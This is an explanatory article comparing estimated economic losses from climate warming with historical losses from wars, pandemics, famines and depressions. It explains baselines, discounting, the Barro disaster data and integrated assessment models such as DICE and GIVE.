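# The economic cost of climate change compared with wars, famines, pandemics and depressions

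## How a loss from warming can be compared with a loss from a war

The economic cost of climate change is the output and consumption that people lose because the planet warms. Heat lowers harvests and slows outdoor work, floods wreck roads and houses, and building sea walls uses money that could have been spent on other things. Economists try to express these losses as a single percentage of income. That percentage is hard to interpret on its own, so they often compare it with the losses from wars, famines, pandemics and depressions.

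Economists disagree about what to compare the loss from warming with. Reason's *Economic Impacts of Climate Change Likely Limited in This Century* quotes the economist Richard Tol as saying that a century of climate change is "about as good/bad for welfare as a ...". The economist Adrien Bilal estimates that a further 2°C of warming by 2100 would halve output. In the Harvard Gazette's *Revising the cost of climate change*, he described that loss as "twice as big as the Great Depression but it's going on forever", but added that people might still be richer in 2100 than they are now.

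Tol's and Bilal's estimates differ mostly because they rely on different evidence about how heat affects an economy. But nobody can weigh that evidence until both losses are in the same unit, and Bilal's two remarks show how easy it is to confuse the units. A climate loss can be twice the size of the Depression and still leave people better off than today, because it is measured against the incomes they would have reached without warming, whereas the Depression was a fall from incomes people already had.

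### Income and the baseline

The usual measure of income is gross domestic product, or GDP. The World Bank defines it as the value that all producers in a country add in a year, plus taxes on products and minus subsidies (reproduced in Our World in Data's *GDP per capita growth*, 2025). It makes no deduction for worn-out machinery or depleted natural resources. Dividing GDP by population gives GDP per person. Because GDP measures production, bombing or flooding a town lowers it only by stopping work, and rebuilding the town raises it.

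World GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, rose from about $3,660 in 1960 to about $11,850 in 2024, an average of 1.85% a year, according to World Bank data in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED database (*Constant GDP per capita for the World*). It fell in only five of those years, and the largest fall was 3.8%, in 2020.

Because of this growth, climate economists measure losses against a baseline, the projected path of the economy without further climate change. A 20% loss in 2100 means that income in 2100 is 20% below that path, not 20% below today's income. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (2024), Bilal and Diego Känzig describe their losses as relative to a baseline trend and "not absolute losses relative to 2024". The baseline is a forecast that nobody will ever observe, whereas people who live through a war can remember what they earned before it.

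### Four ways to state a loss

Suppose a country goes to war and its income per person falls by 10% a year for three years. Without the war, it would have grown by 2% a year.

The war's one-year drop in income is 10%. The peak-to-trough fall, from the highest income before the crisis to the lowest during it, is 27%, because three successive cuts of 10% leave 73% of the original income. The gap against the baseline at the trough is 31%, because the baseline includes the growth that would have happened without the war. All three figures are correct for the same war. Economic historians mostly report peak-to-trough falls, newspapers report one-year drops, and climate economists report the gap against the baseline in a distant year, usually 2100.

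Unlike these units, the permanent-consumption equivalent accounts for how long a loss lasts. It is the constant percentage cut in consumption, starting now and lasting forever, that would be as bad as the actual path of losses. Calculating it requires judging how much less a loss counts for each year it is delayed, and whether losing a tenth of one's income hurts a rich person as much as a poor one. If well-being counts 2% less with each year of delay, and a given percentage loss is equally bad at any income, the result depends far more on recovery than on the depth of the fall. The invented country's war is as bad as a permanent cut of about 4% if the country climbs steadily back to its baseline in the ten years after the trough, and about 30% if it stays 31% below the baseline for good.

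Bilal and Känzig report one scenario in both units climate economists favor. Warming of 2°C between 2024 and 2100 leaves GDP per person 53% below baseline in 2100, and the loss over time is equivalent to a permanent 35% cut in consumption. The second figure is smaller because the worst of the loss is decades away and they also discount the future at 2% a year. A reader who saw the two figures in separate articles could easily mistake them for competing estimates.

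### Turning a percentage into years

A loss of income in 2100 is easier to picture as a delay. At 2% annual growth, world income per person would multiply about 4.4 times in 75 years, from $11,850 to roughly $52,000. A 20% loss from warming would reduce that to about $42,000, or 3.5 times today's level. The economy without warming would have reached $42,000 some 11 years earlier. The loss is also equivalent to growth of 1.7% a year instead of 2%. A 50% loss would leave about $26,000, or 2.2 times today's level, which is equivalent to a delay of 35 years or a reduction in annual growth of 0.9 percentage points.

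In general, if L is the loss as a fraction and g is the growth rate, the delay in years is −ln(1 − L) divided by ln(1 + g). The table uses 2% growth. Its last column gives the permanent-consumption equivalent of a gap that widens steadily for 75 years and then stays constant, under the same two assumptions as for the war.

| Loss against baseline after 75 years | Income, as a multiple of today's | Delay | Cut in annual growth | Permanent-consumption equivalent |
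|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.3 | 1 year | 0.03 points | 1% |
| 10% | 4.0 | 5 years | 0.14 points | 5% |
| 20% | 3.5 | 11 years | 0.30 points | 11% |
| 50% | 2.2 | 35 years | 0.94 points | 30% |

The top row roughly matches Tol's loss of one year of growth. Bilal's halving of output, in the bottom row, equals a loss of 35 years of growth.

The same estimated loss can seem trivial or terrible depending on the unit. A 20% loss of income can be expressed as three tenths of a percentage point off annual growth, which would be hard to distinguish from normal variation in the statistics. It also means that, by the end of the period, annual income is a fifth lower than it would have been without warming. Both descriptions are accurate, and a writer who gives only one has usually chosen it to make the loss look small or large.

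The conversions also depend heavily on the growth rate. A 20% loss is equivalent to a delay of 11 years at 2% growth, 12 years at 1.85% (the world average since 1960), and 22 years at 1%. At 1% growth, income would only about double in 75 years, so a 50% loss would leave people with almost the same income as today. At 2% growth, the loss would have to exceed 77% before people at the end of the period were poorer than people today.

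The discount rate can change whether warming or a war ranks as worse. At a rate of 2%, a gap from warming that reaches 20% after 75 years is equivalent to a loss of 11%, compared with 4% for the hypothetical war with full recovery. At 4%, the equivalent losses are about 7% for warming and about 8% for the war, because the war does its damage early and a higher discount rate gives less weight to later losses.

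### Degrees and scenarios

Climate researchers measure warming from the average temperature of 1850–1900, which stands in for the pre-industrial climate. According to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, the world was already about 1.1°C warmer than that in 2011–2020. The starting point matters when someone quotes a loss "per degree" or "for 2°C". Bilal and Känzig's 2°C is further warming, on top of what has already happened, so it equals about 3°C above pre-industrial levels.

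Projections of warming use two sets of labels. The Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) describe how much heat-trapping gas is in the air. The number in each name is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square meter, so RCP2.6 is a low pathway and RCP8.5 is a very high one, whose likelihood researchers dispute. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSP1 to SSP5) describe a society's population, its economic growth, and how hard it would be for that society to cut emissions or adapt. The IPCC notes that emissions scenarios built on the SSPs can lead to low or high warming, depending on how far governments cut emissions. A label such as SSP5-8.5 combines a fast-growing society with very high emissions.

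The SSP matters as much as the temperature when comparing a loss from warming with a loss from a war, because it sets the income against which the loss is measured. The Cato Institute's *Cleaning Our Mess* (2022) gives an extreme case in which the planet warms by 8.6°C by 2200 under SSP5-8.5. Estimates by the economist William Nordhaus then imply a loss of GDP per person as large as the Great Depression's. Unlike the Depression's, this loss would not pass after a decade or two. But it would come after two centuries of growth, which at 2% a year would multiply income more than fiftyfold.

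Many published charts omit this information. A chart in the IPCC's *Cross-Working Group Box ECONOMIC* plots estimates of global damage against degrees of warming, all as the annual percentage loss relative to GDP without additional climate change. According to its caption, the estimates can belong to different future years and different societies. Two estimates of a 10% loss at 3°C may therefore describe people with quite different incomes.

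### The IPCC's comparison with 2009 and 2020

The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report contains probably the most official comparison of this kind, and it mixes units. Its *Technical Summary* says that with warming above 4°C and limited adaptation, the yearly shortfall in world output by 2100, compared with a world that had not warmed, "could exceed" the economic losses from the Great Recession of 2008–2009 and the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020.

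The IPCC's *AR6 WGII Chapter 16*, on key risks, gives a decline in global GDP of 10–23% by 2100 at about 4°C of warming, counting only the effects of temperature and assuming adaptation stays at historical levels. It compares this with falls of about 5% in the Great Recession and about 3% in the COVID-19 pandemic. It also cites studies that use other methods or assume less warming or better adaptation, which find declines of only 1–8%. According to the *Technical Summary*, the results varied too widely for the IPCC to name a best estimate or a robust range.

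Charles Kenny objected in the Center for Global Development's *Climate Change May Have Only Small Effects on Long-Run Global GDP* that the IPCC was comparing one-year declines with a gap against baseline that builds up over 90 years. World GDP fell from $62.9 trillion to $62.1 trillion in 2009 and from $84.7 trillion to $81.9 trillion in 2020. Kenny also worked through the study behind the 23% figure. In that study, the world economy is about 15.6 times larger in 2100 than in 2010 without climate change, and about 12 times larger with it.

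The drop in Kenny's figures, from $62.9 trillion to $62.1 trillion, is 1.3%, and the fall per person in the World Bank series is 2.5%. Neither is close to the IPCC's 5%. But income in 2009 was 5.3% below where it would have stood if it had kept growing at its long-run rate after 2007. If the IPCC's figure is a similar shortfall from trend, the IPCC measured its two recessions differently, because its 3% for the pandemic is close to the plain one-year drop. Measured as a shortfall from trend, the 2020 loss is 5.6% per person.

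Kenny is right about the mismatch, but it does not only make the climate loss look larger. The chapter notes that climate losses, unlike past recessions, would recur every year. World income per person was back above its 2008 level by 2010 and above its 2019 level by 2021, though in 2024 it was still about 1.4% below the pre-pandemic trend. If that gap now closes, the pandemic's lost output was as bad as a permanent cut of roughly 0.25%, using the same 2% discount rate as before and leaving out deaths. A climate loss that grows to 10–23% by 2100 and stays there is as bad as a permanent cut of 5–13%. On that scale, "could exceed" is a very weak claim. Even a loss that reached only 1% in 2100 would exceed the pandemic's, since it is as bad as a permanent cut of about 0.5%. This is mainly because output recovered so fast after 2020.

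## How far wars, depressions, pandemics and famines cut output

The recessions of 2009 and 2020 were mild next to what many countries went through between 1914 and 1945. Germany lost nearly three-quarters of its output per person between 1944 and 1946. Most of the figures that economists quote for such collapses come from work that Robert Barro, an economist at Harvard, began in order to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe government bills. He proposed that investors want compensation for the small chance of an economic catastrophe, and to test this he needed to know how often catastrophes happen and how severe they are. Economists have since used his figures in arguments about climate policy.

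### Counting macroeconomic disasters

Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, defined a disaster as a cumulative fall of at least 15% in GDP per person from peak to trough, however many years it took. He counted the whole fall because he thought of a war or depression as a state that a country enters without knowing how long it will last or how it will end. He searched the twentieth-century records of 35 countries, of which 20 were in the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies), eight in Latin America and seven in Asia. He found 60 disasters, with a mean fall of 29%. Sixty disasters in 3,500 country-years (35 countries over 100 years) gave a country a 1.7% chance of entering a disaster in any given year.

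He left out five other large falls that came just after a world war, including one of 28% in the United States between 1944 and 1947. Output fell in those cases because governments stopped buying weapons. Household spending held up, except possibly in Canada after the First World War.

That exclusion points to a weakness in GDP as a measure of wartime hardship, since a tank adds as much to GDP as food of the same value. So in *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, Barro and Ursúa (2008) also collected figures on consumer spending. They went back to 1870 and lowered the threshold to 10%.

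| | Barro, GDP | Barro and Ursúa, GDP | Barro and Ursúa, consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 20th century | 1870–2006 | 1870–2006 |
| Smallest fall counted | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| Countries | 35 | 36 | 24 |
| Disasters | 60 | 152 | 95 |
| Mean fall | 29% | 21% | 22% |
| Mean years from peak to trough | 3.9 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Chance of entering one, per year | 1.7% | 3.7% | 3.6% |

(The 3.9 years is an average of the dates that Barro lists for his 60 cases.)

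Barro and Ursúa calculated the yearly chance of a disaster starting slightly differently. They divided the number of disasters by the number of years in which a country was not already in one. There were 152 disasters and 4,123 such years, which gives a chance of 3.7%. A disaster already under way had a roughly 28% chance of ending in any given year.

The two studies' results are closer than they look in the table. If Barro's 15% threshold is applied to Barro and Ursúa's GDP data, the number of cases drops from 152 to 83, the mean fall rises to 28% and the yearly chance of a disaster drops to 1.9%. Most of the extra cases are deep recessions that narrowly missed Barro's cutoff. The collapses people usually think of as disasters are much rarer. Only 14 of the 152 cases reached 40%, and the yearly chance of a fall that large was about 0.3%.

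In 112 of the 152 cases, the country was not fighting a war, and GDP per person fell by 17% on average. In the 40 wartime cases, the average fall was about 32%, calculated from the same figures.

These are averages across countries, so a crisis in Iceland counts as much as one in the United States. They also exclude any recovery after the trough. Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues (2013), in *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, estimate that about half of the typical drop in consumption later reverses.

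### The world wars and the Great Depression

The Second World War was the worst economic disaster since 1870. Barro and Ursúa found 25 cases in which GDP per person fell by at least 10%, with an average fall of 36%. They found 27 such cases for the First World War, with an average fall of 21%, and 22 for the Great Depression, with an average fall of 22%. Their counts for the wars include neutral countries.

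The table gives their peak-to-trough falls for eight countries, in percent, with GDP per person first and consumption per person second.

| Country | First World War | Great Depression | Second World War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 36 / 42 | 28 / 12 | 74 / 41 |
| Belgium | 48 / 45 | 12 / 9 | 45 / 53 |
| Netherlands | 26 / 44 | 13 / 5 | 52 / 54 |
| France | 29 / 22 | 19 / 6 | 41 / 58 |
| Japan | under 10 / under 10 | under 10 / under 10 | 50 / 64 |
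| Australia | 12 / 24 | 22 / 23 | 14 / 30 |
| United Kingdom | rose 2 / 17 | under 10 / under 10 | rose 1 / 17 |
| United States | under 10 / under 10 | 29 / 21 | under 10 / under 10 |

People who compare warming with "the Great Depression" usually mean the American one, which was among the worst. Canada (35%) and Chile (36%) lost more output, while Britain and Japan did not reach the threshold. For most of Europe, the wars were far worse than the Depression.

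The measured economic loss from a war depends on whether it is based on GDP or consumption. Britain's GDP rose slightly in both world wars while its people consumed 17% less, because the extra output went to the military. Across 31 matched cases in countries at war, consumption fell by 32% on average and GDP by 27%. Germany in the Second World War was an exception, because its output held up for much of the war but then collapsed, and GDP fell further than consumption.

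World totals are harder to find, and the averages above can't replace them because they leave out every country whose output grew, or fell by less than 10%. World output is commonly estimated to have fallen by about 15% between 1929 and 1932, during the Great Depression. The World Bank's *Understanding the depth of the 2020 global recession in 5 charts* lists 14 global recessions since 1870, including 1914, 1917–1921, 1930–1932 and 1945–1946, but none from 1939 to 1944. The world economy as a whole did not enter recession until World War II was ending, partly because arms production had been booming.

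After 1945, economic disasters became rare in rich countries but stayed common elsewhere. Barro and Ursúa count six GDP disasters in the OECD since the war, two of which were the British and American demobilizations. They count 24 in other countries, with an average decline of 17%. These include the Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s and Argentina's currency collapse in 2001–2002.

### The influenza of 1918–1920

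The influenza pandemic began in 1918, the last year of the First World War, so a country's output that year reflects both. Barro, Ursúa and Weng (2020) tried to separate their effects in *The Coronavirus and the Great Influenza Pandemic*.

The influenza pandemic that began in 1918 killed an estimated 36.9 million people in 48 countries with 92% of the world's population. That scales up to about 40 million deaths worldwide, or 2.1% of everyone alive. India alone lost 16.7 million people, 5.2% of its population. The United States lost 0.5%, and Australia, which kept the virus out during 1918 with a quarantine, lost 0.3%. Other estimates are higher. *Covid-19*, a study of how pandemics affect insurers, cites a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention figure of at least 50 million deaths.

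Barro and colleagues then estimated how growth per person in each country and year varied with the share of the population that died of influenza and the share that died in combat. Their data covered 42 countries from 1901 to 1929. The method works only because the two death rates did not move together. India lost 5.2% of its people to influenza and less than 0.01% in combat, while Germany lost 0.8% to influenza and 2.7% in combat. Many countries had the influenza but did not fight in the war. The sample includes 6.2 million combat deaths, well short of the war's total toll of around 20 million. But historians can count combat deaths most accurately, and Barro and colleagues use them only to gauge how intensely each country fought.

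Each 1% of the population that died of influenza was associated with a fall of about 3% in GDP per person. Multiplying this by the world death rate of 2.1% gives the main estimate, that influenza cut GDP in the typical country by 6%. The equivalent fall in consumption was 8%. The same method gives an estimated fall of 8.4% in GDP per person from the war.

The 6% estimate for influenza is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to about 11%. It also depends on which death rate is used in the calculation. The 2.1% is the share of the world's population that died, and India's deaths raise that figure. The average country in the paper's list lost 1.4%, which would imply a fall of about 4%. For the war, the paper uses the average country's death rate instead.

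The estimate fits some countries better than others. It implies a loss of 15.6% for India, where GDP per person fell by 14.6%, though that fall began from a peak in 1916, before the virus arrived. It implies a loss of only 1.5% for the United States, where GDP per person fell by 12% between 1918 and 1921. But the largest American drop came in 1921, well after most of the deaths, and Barro and colleagues conclude that influenza was probably not the main cause.

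### World output in 2009 and 2020

The measured size of a modern world recession depends on how statisticians combine countries' output. Converting it to dollars at market exchange rates gives more weight to rich countries, while adjusting for what money buys in each place (purchasing power parity) gives more weight to China, India and other poorer economies. The 1.3% drop in Charles Kenny's figures for 2009 is at market exchange rates. A chart in Our World in Data's *How fast is the global economy growing*, based on International Monetary Fund (IMF) figures, shows growth of about zero for the same year. *Global recessions* (Kose, Sugawara and Terrones, 2020) found that the 2009 recession was far deeper than the world recessions of 1975, 1982 and 1991.

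World output fell in 2020 by 3.0% at market exchange rates and 2.7% at purchasing power parity, according to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). At purchasing power parity, it then grew by 6.7% in 2021. Some countries had much larger falls in 2020, including Spain and Peru (10.9% each), the United Kingdom (10.0%) and Italy (8.9%), while China's economy grew by 2.3%. Spain, Peru and the United Kingdom would meet Barro and Ursúa's 10% threshold on that year's fall alone.

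The 2020 recession was the deepest since 1945–1946, but it was milder than first estimated. Using forecasts made during the year, the World Bank described it as more than twice as deep as the 2009 recession. In the Bank's later data, output per person fell only about one and a half times as much as in 2009.

### Famines, and why deaths can leave little trace in GDP

None of the World Bank's 14 global recessions falls in 1959–1961, when China had probably the deadliest famine in history. Estimates of deaths range from about 15 million to 45 million. A common middle figure, 30 million, would be between 4% and 5% of China's population, roughly twice the worldwide death rate from influenza in 1918–1920.

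China's output collapsed after 1960, the famine's deadliest year. By the official statistics, GDP was roughly flat that year, then fell by 27% in 1961 and another 6% in 1962. Angus Maddison, the economic historian whose long-run figures Barro used, put the fall in GDP per person at closer to a fifth. The Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialize quickly, caused both the famine and the fall in output by taking labor from farms and leaving the country with factories it could not keep running. The deaths themselves explain little of the decline. Officials also inflated production figures during the campaign, so nobody knows the true level from which output fell.

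The Bengal famine of 1943 killed perhaps two to three million people in a province of about 60 million. According to Barro, GDP per person in India as a whole fell by 12% between 1943 and 1948. Income per person was therefore at its peak in the year of the famine. The later fall spanned the end of wartime production and the partition of India, so it does not measure the cost of the famine.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Deaths reduce output, but they also reduce the number of people who share it. Suppose that workers receive two-thirds of national income and the owners of land, buildings and machines receive the rest. In the standard model of production, if a fraction d of the population dies and the land and machines survive, output per survivor is multiplied by

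(1 − d)^(−1/3).

When 2.1% of people die, total output falls by 1.4%, but output per survivor rises by 0.7%. Some evidence from 1918 fits this pattern. *The impact of China's non-pharmaceutical interventions on economic growth during COVID-19* cites a study by Brainerd and Siegler that linked influenza in the United States to faster growth in income per person over the following decade, but it also cites a study of Italy by Carillo and Jappelli that found a 6.5% drop in growth per person.

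The effect on output also depends on who dies. Famines mostly kill the poor, whose work adds little to measured output. If 5% of a population dies, and the dead had been earning a third of the average income, average income rises by about 3.5% even though no survivor is any richer. In Bengal, many of the dead were landless laborers and their families. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that they starved mainly because wartime inflation had raised the price of rice beyond what they could afford. He calculated that the province's food supply was only about 5% below its recent average. On his account, a famine can kill millions with almost no fall in production. Other historians think the shortage was worse.

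So when a catastrophe does cut GDP per person, the cause is usually something other than the deaths. Barro and colleagues estimate that a combat death rate of 1% went with a fall of about 18% in GDP per person, six times the fall that went with the same death rate from influenza. Wars also wreck factories, cut off trade and take workers away from civilian jobs. In a pandemic, much of the loss comes from people trying to avoid infection. *Pandemic risk* reports a World Bank estimate that a repeat of the 1918 influenza might reduce world GDP by about 5%, with these efforts accounting for some 60% of the loss. The 1918 influenza also killed unusually many young adults, which left more dependents for each worker.

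### How reliable the older figures are

Few governments calculated GDP before the mid-twentieth century. Historians have reconstructed earlier figures from surviving records, which are worst for the disaster years. Barro's 2006 study relied on Maddison's figures, but Barro and Ursúa later found that Maddison had often filled gaps with guesses. He had assumed that Belgium's output moved in step with France's in both world wars, that Mexico's grew smoothly through its revolution, and that Germany's followed a straight line from 1944 to 1946.

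Their replacements are better but still approximate. For Belgium in the First World War, they combined the output of coal, iron and steel with the number of cattle and the amount of malt that breweries imported. Between the first study and the second, such revisions raised Belgium's estimated fall in the Second World War from 24% to 45% and Indonesia's from 36% to 54%. They reduced the estimated American fall after the war from 28% to 16%.

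Barro and Ursúa also smoothed each country's figures over several years, which removes brief dips and many measurement errors. This cut the number of GDP disasters from 152 to 70 but barely changed the mean fall. Some of the 82 that disappeared were real but short recessions rather than measurement errors. Even so, the count, and with it the yearly probability of a disaster, is much less certain than the mean fall.

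A bigger problem is that the 2008 sample leaves out China, Russia, Poland and every African country except South Africa. Barro and Ursúa also dropped Malaysia and Singapore because both lack data for the Second World War, when they almost certainly had disasters. Counting only their recorded years would have made disasters look too rare. The same bias affects the whole sample, because war and state collapse destroy statistics. Among countries with shorter records, Barro found a fall of 75% in Iraq between 1987 and 1991, and 25 falls of at least 15% in former communist countries during the 1990s. The influenza study has GDP figures for China and Russia, but not for Kenya, Madagascar, Mauritius, Nigeria and Guatemala, which had some of the highest death rates.

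### The events side by side

The figures in the table below measure different things. Those for the wars and the Depression are averages over only the countries that had disasters, so they overstate the worldwide fall. The influenza figure is a statistical estimate, and those for 2009 and 2020 are for world output per person. The death tolls for the Second World War and the two famines are broad ranges from historians and demographers. The toll for Covid-19 is the World Health Organization's estimate of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years. Durations for the wars and the Depression are averages calculated from the dates in Barro's list.

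| Event | Deaths | Fall in GDP per person | Time from peak to trough |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | about 20 million | 21% on average in 27 disasters | 3.9 years |
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | about 40 million | about 6% in the typical country | up to 3 years |
| Great Depression | no agreed figure | 22% on average in 22 disasters | 3.6 years |
| Second World War | 60–80 million | 36% on average in 25 disasters | 4.2 years |
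| Bengal famine, 1943 | 2–3 million | none visible in India's figures for 1943 | none |
| Chinese famine, 1959–1961 | 15–45 million | about 20–30% in China | 2–3 years |
| Great Recession, 2009 | no agreed figure | 2.5% worldwide | 1 year |
| Covid-19, 2020 | about 15 million in 2020–2021 | 3.8% worldwide | 1 year |

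## How integrated assessment models turn warming into lost income

Economists can't measure losses that will happen in 2100, so they calculate them with an integrated assessment model, which represents how an economy produces emissions, how those emissions warm the climate, and how warming damages the economy. William Nordhaus built the best-known one, DICE (the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), around 1990, and it helped win him a Nobel prize in 2018. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024) published a revised version, DICE-2023, in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*.

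If governments keep to current climate policies, DICE-2023 projects 3.6°C of warming by 2100 and a loss of 4.4% of that year's output. At 2% annual growth, the economy would reach the same level of output a little over two years later than it would without the loss. This estimate is much closer to Tol's estimate of one year of lost growth than to Bilal's estimate that output would be halved. It depends mainly on one short formula for damage.

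### From output to temperature

The calculation begins with world output, Q:

Q = (1 − Λ) × (1 − Ω) × A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

K is the stock of machines and buildings, L is the number of people, and A is productivity. Ω is the fraction of output lost to warming, and Λ is the fraction that people spend on cutting emissions. The exponents mean that 1% more capital raises output by about 0.3%.

In DICE, population follows United Nations projections and levels off at about 10.8 billion, and productivity grows along a path that the modelers set in advance. Warming lowers the level of output each year, which also leaves a little less to invest, but by assumption it cannot slow technical progress. Economists who find that heat slows growth itself get far larger losses.

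Output produces emissions. In the working-paper version of *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) put industrial emissions in 2020 at 0.29 tons of carbon dioxide per $1,000 of output and assume that this ratio initially falls by 1.5% a year. If output grows by 3% a year, emissions still rise by about 1.5% a year. Land clearing and other gases, such as methane, add to the total.

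Oceans and plants absorb part of the carbon dioxide, but they absorb a smaller share as emissions add up. In a comparison of climate models that Barrage and Nordhaus cite, 30% of a pulse of 100 billion tons of carbon was still in the air after a century, compared with 70% of a pulse of 5,000 billion tons. Earlier versions of DICE left this effect out.

The carbon dioxide that stays in the air then warms the planet. Each doubling of its concentration adds 3.93 watts of heating per square meter, which eventually raises the temperature by 3°C. The concentration is now about 50% above its pre-industrial level, which by the same formula means about 1.75°C of eventual warming from carbon dioxide alone. A little under 60% of the warming arrives within a decade or so. The rest takes centuries, because the deep ocean warms slowly.

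### The damage formula

A damage function turns the temperature into a loss of output. The one in DICE-2023 is

Ω = 0.003467 × T²,

where T is warming since 1765 in degrees Celsius. Barrage and Nordhaus got the coefficient by adding up three losses at 3°C. Published studies of global damage gave 1.62% of output. A study of tipping points, which are abrupt and hard-to-reverse changes such as the collapse of an ice sheet, gave another 1%. They added 0.5% on their own judgment for everything the studies had missed. The total is 3.12%, and dividing it by 3² gives 0.003467.

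| Warming since 1765 | Loss of output | Delay at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 1.4% | 0.7 years |
| 3°C | 3.1% | 1.6 years |
| 4°C | 5.5% | 2.9 years |
| 6°C | 12.5% | 6.7 years |

Because the formula squares the temperature increase, each degree of warming costs more than the one before. Going from 1°C to 2°C costs about 1% of output, and going from 3°C to 4°C costs about 2.4%. The formula also implies that the world is already losing 0.4% of output a year from the 1.1°C of warming so far.

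In DICE, the loss reaches 10%, Barro and Ursúa's threshold for a disaster, at 5.4°C of warming. But Barrage and Nordhaus fitted the formula to estimates for 1°C to 4°C, and they warn against using it for higher temperatures, where there is very little evidence. The last row of the table is therefore an extrapolation, and it depends heavily on squaring the temperature. A straight line through the same 3.1% at 3°C would give 6% at 6°C, while a cubic curve would give 25%.

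The percentages also measure different things. Barrage and Nordhaus include losses that never pass through a market, such as damage to health, where studies have estimated their monetary value. So a loss of 3.1% is not a forecast that measured GDP will be 3.1% lower. The historical figures for wars and pandemics do not include a monetary value for the lives lost.

### Discounting and the Ramsey rule

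Governments mostly use these models to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the present value of all future damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. In effect, the modeler adds a ton to one year's emissions, recalculates consumption in every later year, and adds up the discounted differences.

The discount rate greatly affects cost estimates because most of the damage comes late. Damage of $100 in 80 years has a present value of $45 at a discount rate of 1%, and $2 at a rate of 5%. Barrage and Nordhaus put the social cost of a ton emitted in 2020 at $66 with their preferred discounting and current policies. With constant rates, they get $485 at 1%, $176 at 2%, $87 at 3% and $32 at 5%.

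Most climate economists set the rate with a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + η × g

Here r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The first term, ρ, is pure time preference, which is how much less well-being counts for each year of delay. In the second term, η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1.5, a person whose consumption rises by 1% values an extra dollar about 1.5% less.

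In their working paper, Barrage and Nordhaus set ρ at 1% and η at 1.5. With growth of 2.3%, the rule gives a discount rate of about 4.5%, which is their figure for 2020. About 3.5 points of that come from expected growth and 1 point from pure time preference.

So a forecast of growth can make future losses count for less even if the forecaster cares about all generations equally. The table below shows how much a loss in 75 years counts compared with the same loss today, with ρ set to zero and η to 1.5.

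| Growth per year | Income in 75 years, as a multiple of today's | Weight of losing one dollar | Weight of losing 1% of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 2.1 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| 2% | 4.4 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| 3% | 9.2 | 0.04 | 0.33 |

The last column matters more for DICE because its damages are a percentage of output and so grow with the economy. Richer people lose more dollars to the same warming, which offsets part of the discounting. If η were 1, losing 1% of income would count the same at any growth rate. The permanent-consumption equivalents given earlier for warming and war are based on an η of 1 and a ρ of 2%. A higher η would reduce the weight of warming relative to a war today.

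Under the same rule, if warming were bad enough to stop growth, future people would be poorer than forecast and their losses would count for more. A modeler who fixes the discount rate in advance misses this effect.

In the published version of DICE-2023, Barrage and Nordhaus changed how they calculate the 4.5%. They now add 2.5 points for risk, assuming that investments in cutting emissions share about half of the economy's general risk, and subtract a small but growing amount for uncertainty about growth. They admit that the evidence for the risk adjustment is thin. Economists also disagree about the value of ρ, and Nordhaus's long dispute with the British economist Nicholas Stern was largely about this.

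### How FUND, PAGE and GIVE differ from DICE

When the US government first set an official social cost of carbon in 2010, it averaged the results of DICE and two other models, FUND and PAGE.

Richard Tol built FUND (the Climate Framework for Uncertainty, Negotiation and Distribution) in the 1990s. It has separate formulas for farming, health, energy use, sea level and other kinds of damage in each of 16 regions. Many of these damages shrink as a region gets richer. The model also includes gains, since milder winters cut heating bills and extra carbon dioxide helps crops grow. *A meta-analysis of the total economic impact of climate change* (Tol, 2024) lists published estimates, including his own from 2002, which shows a net gain of 2.3% of income at 1°C.

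Chris Hope of Cambridge University built PAGE (Policy Analysis of the Greenhouse Effect) to deal with uncertainty. He gives each uncertain quantity a range and runs the model thousands of times, drawing different values from those ranges. In some runs, warming crosses a threshold and causes a large extra loss. His central estimates are still low. Tol lists one from 2011 of a 0.7% loss of income at 3°C of warming, with a range of 0.3% to 1.8%.

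Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, built GIVE (the Greenhouse Gas Impact Value Estimator) after the US National Academies criticized the three older models as out of date. GIVE estimates the cost of emitting an extra ton of carbon dioxide, whereas Nordhaus designed DICE mainly to find the best climate policy. They ran GIVE 10,000 times with different paths for population, growth, emissions, climate and damage. Their average social cost of carbon is $185 a ton, compared with the $51 the US government was then using, and 90% of the results fall between $44 and $413.

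They also broke down why their figure is higher than the $44 they got from the 2016 version of DICE. Updating the climate and economic projections and the discounting method raised the estimate to $59. New damage functions raised it to $80, and lowering the near-term discount rate from 3% to 2% raised it to $185. The lower discount rate accounts for about three-quarters of the total increase.

Rennert and colleagues chose a ρ of 0.2% and an η of 1.24. In their median projection, income per person grows by an average of only 0.88% a year until 2300, which gives a discount rate of about 1.3% under the Ramsey rule. Each run's discount rate depends on its own growth, so damage counts for more in the runs where people stay poor.

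GIVE covers only four kinds of damage. Deaths from heat, net of the deaths that milder winters prevent, account for $90 of the $185, farming for $84, energy for $9 and sea-level rise for $2. The sea-level figure is small partly because the damage comes late and partly because the model assumes that people on every stretch of coast choose the cheapest response. The figure for deaths depends on the dollar value placed on a life. Rennert and colleagues use about $10 million for an American in 2020 and scale it with national income, so a death in a country with a tenth of American income counts for about $1 million.

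Nearly half of the $185 is therefore not lost income, so it is risky to convert a social cost of carbon back into a percentage of GDP and compare that with a recession.

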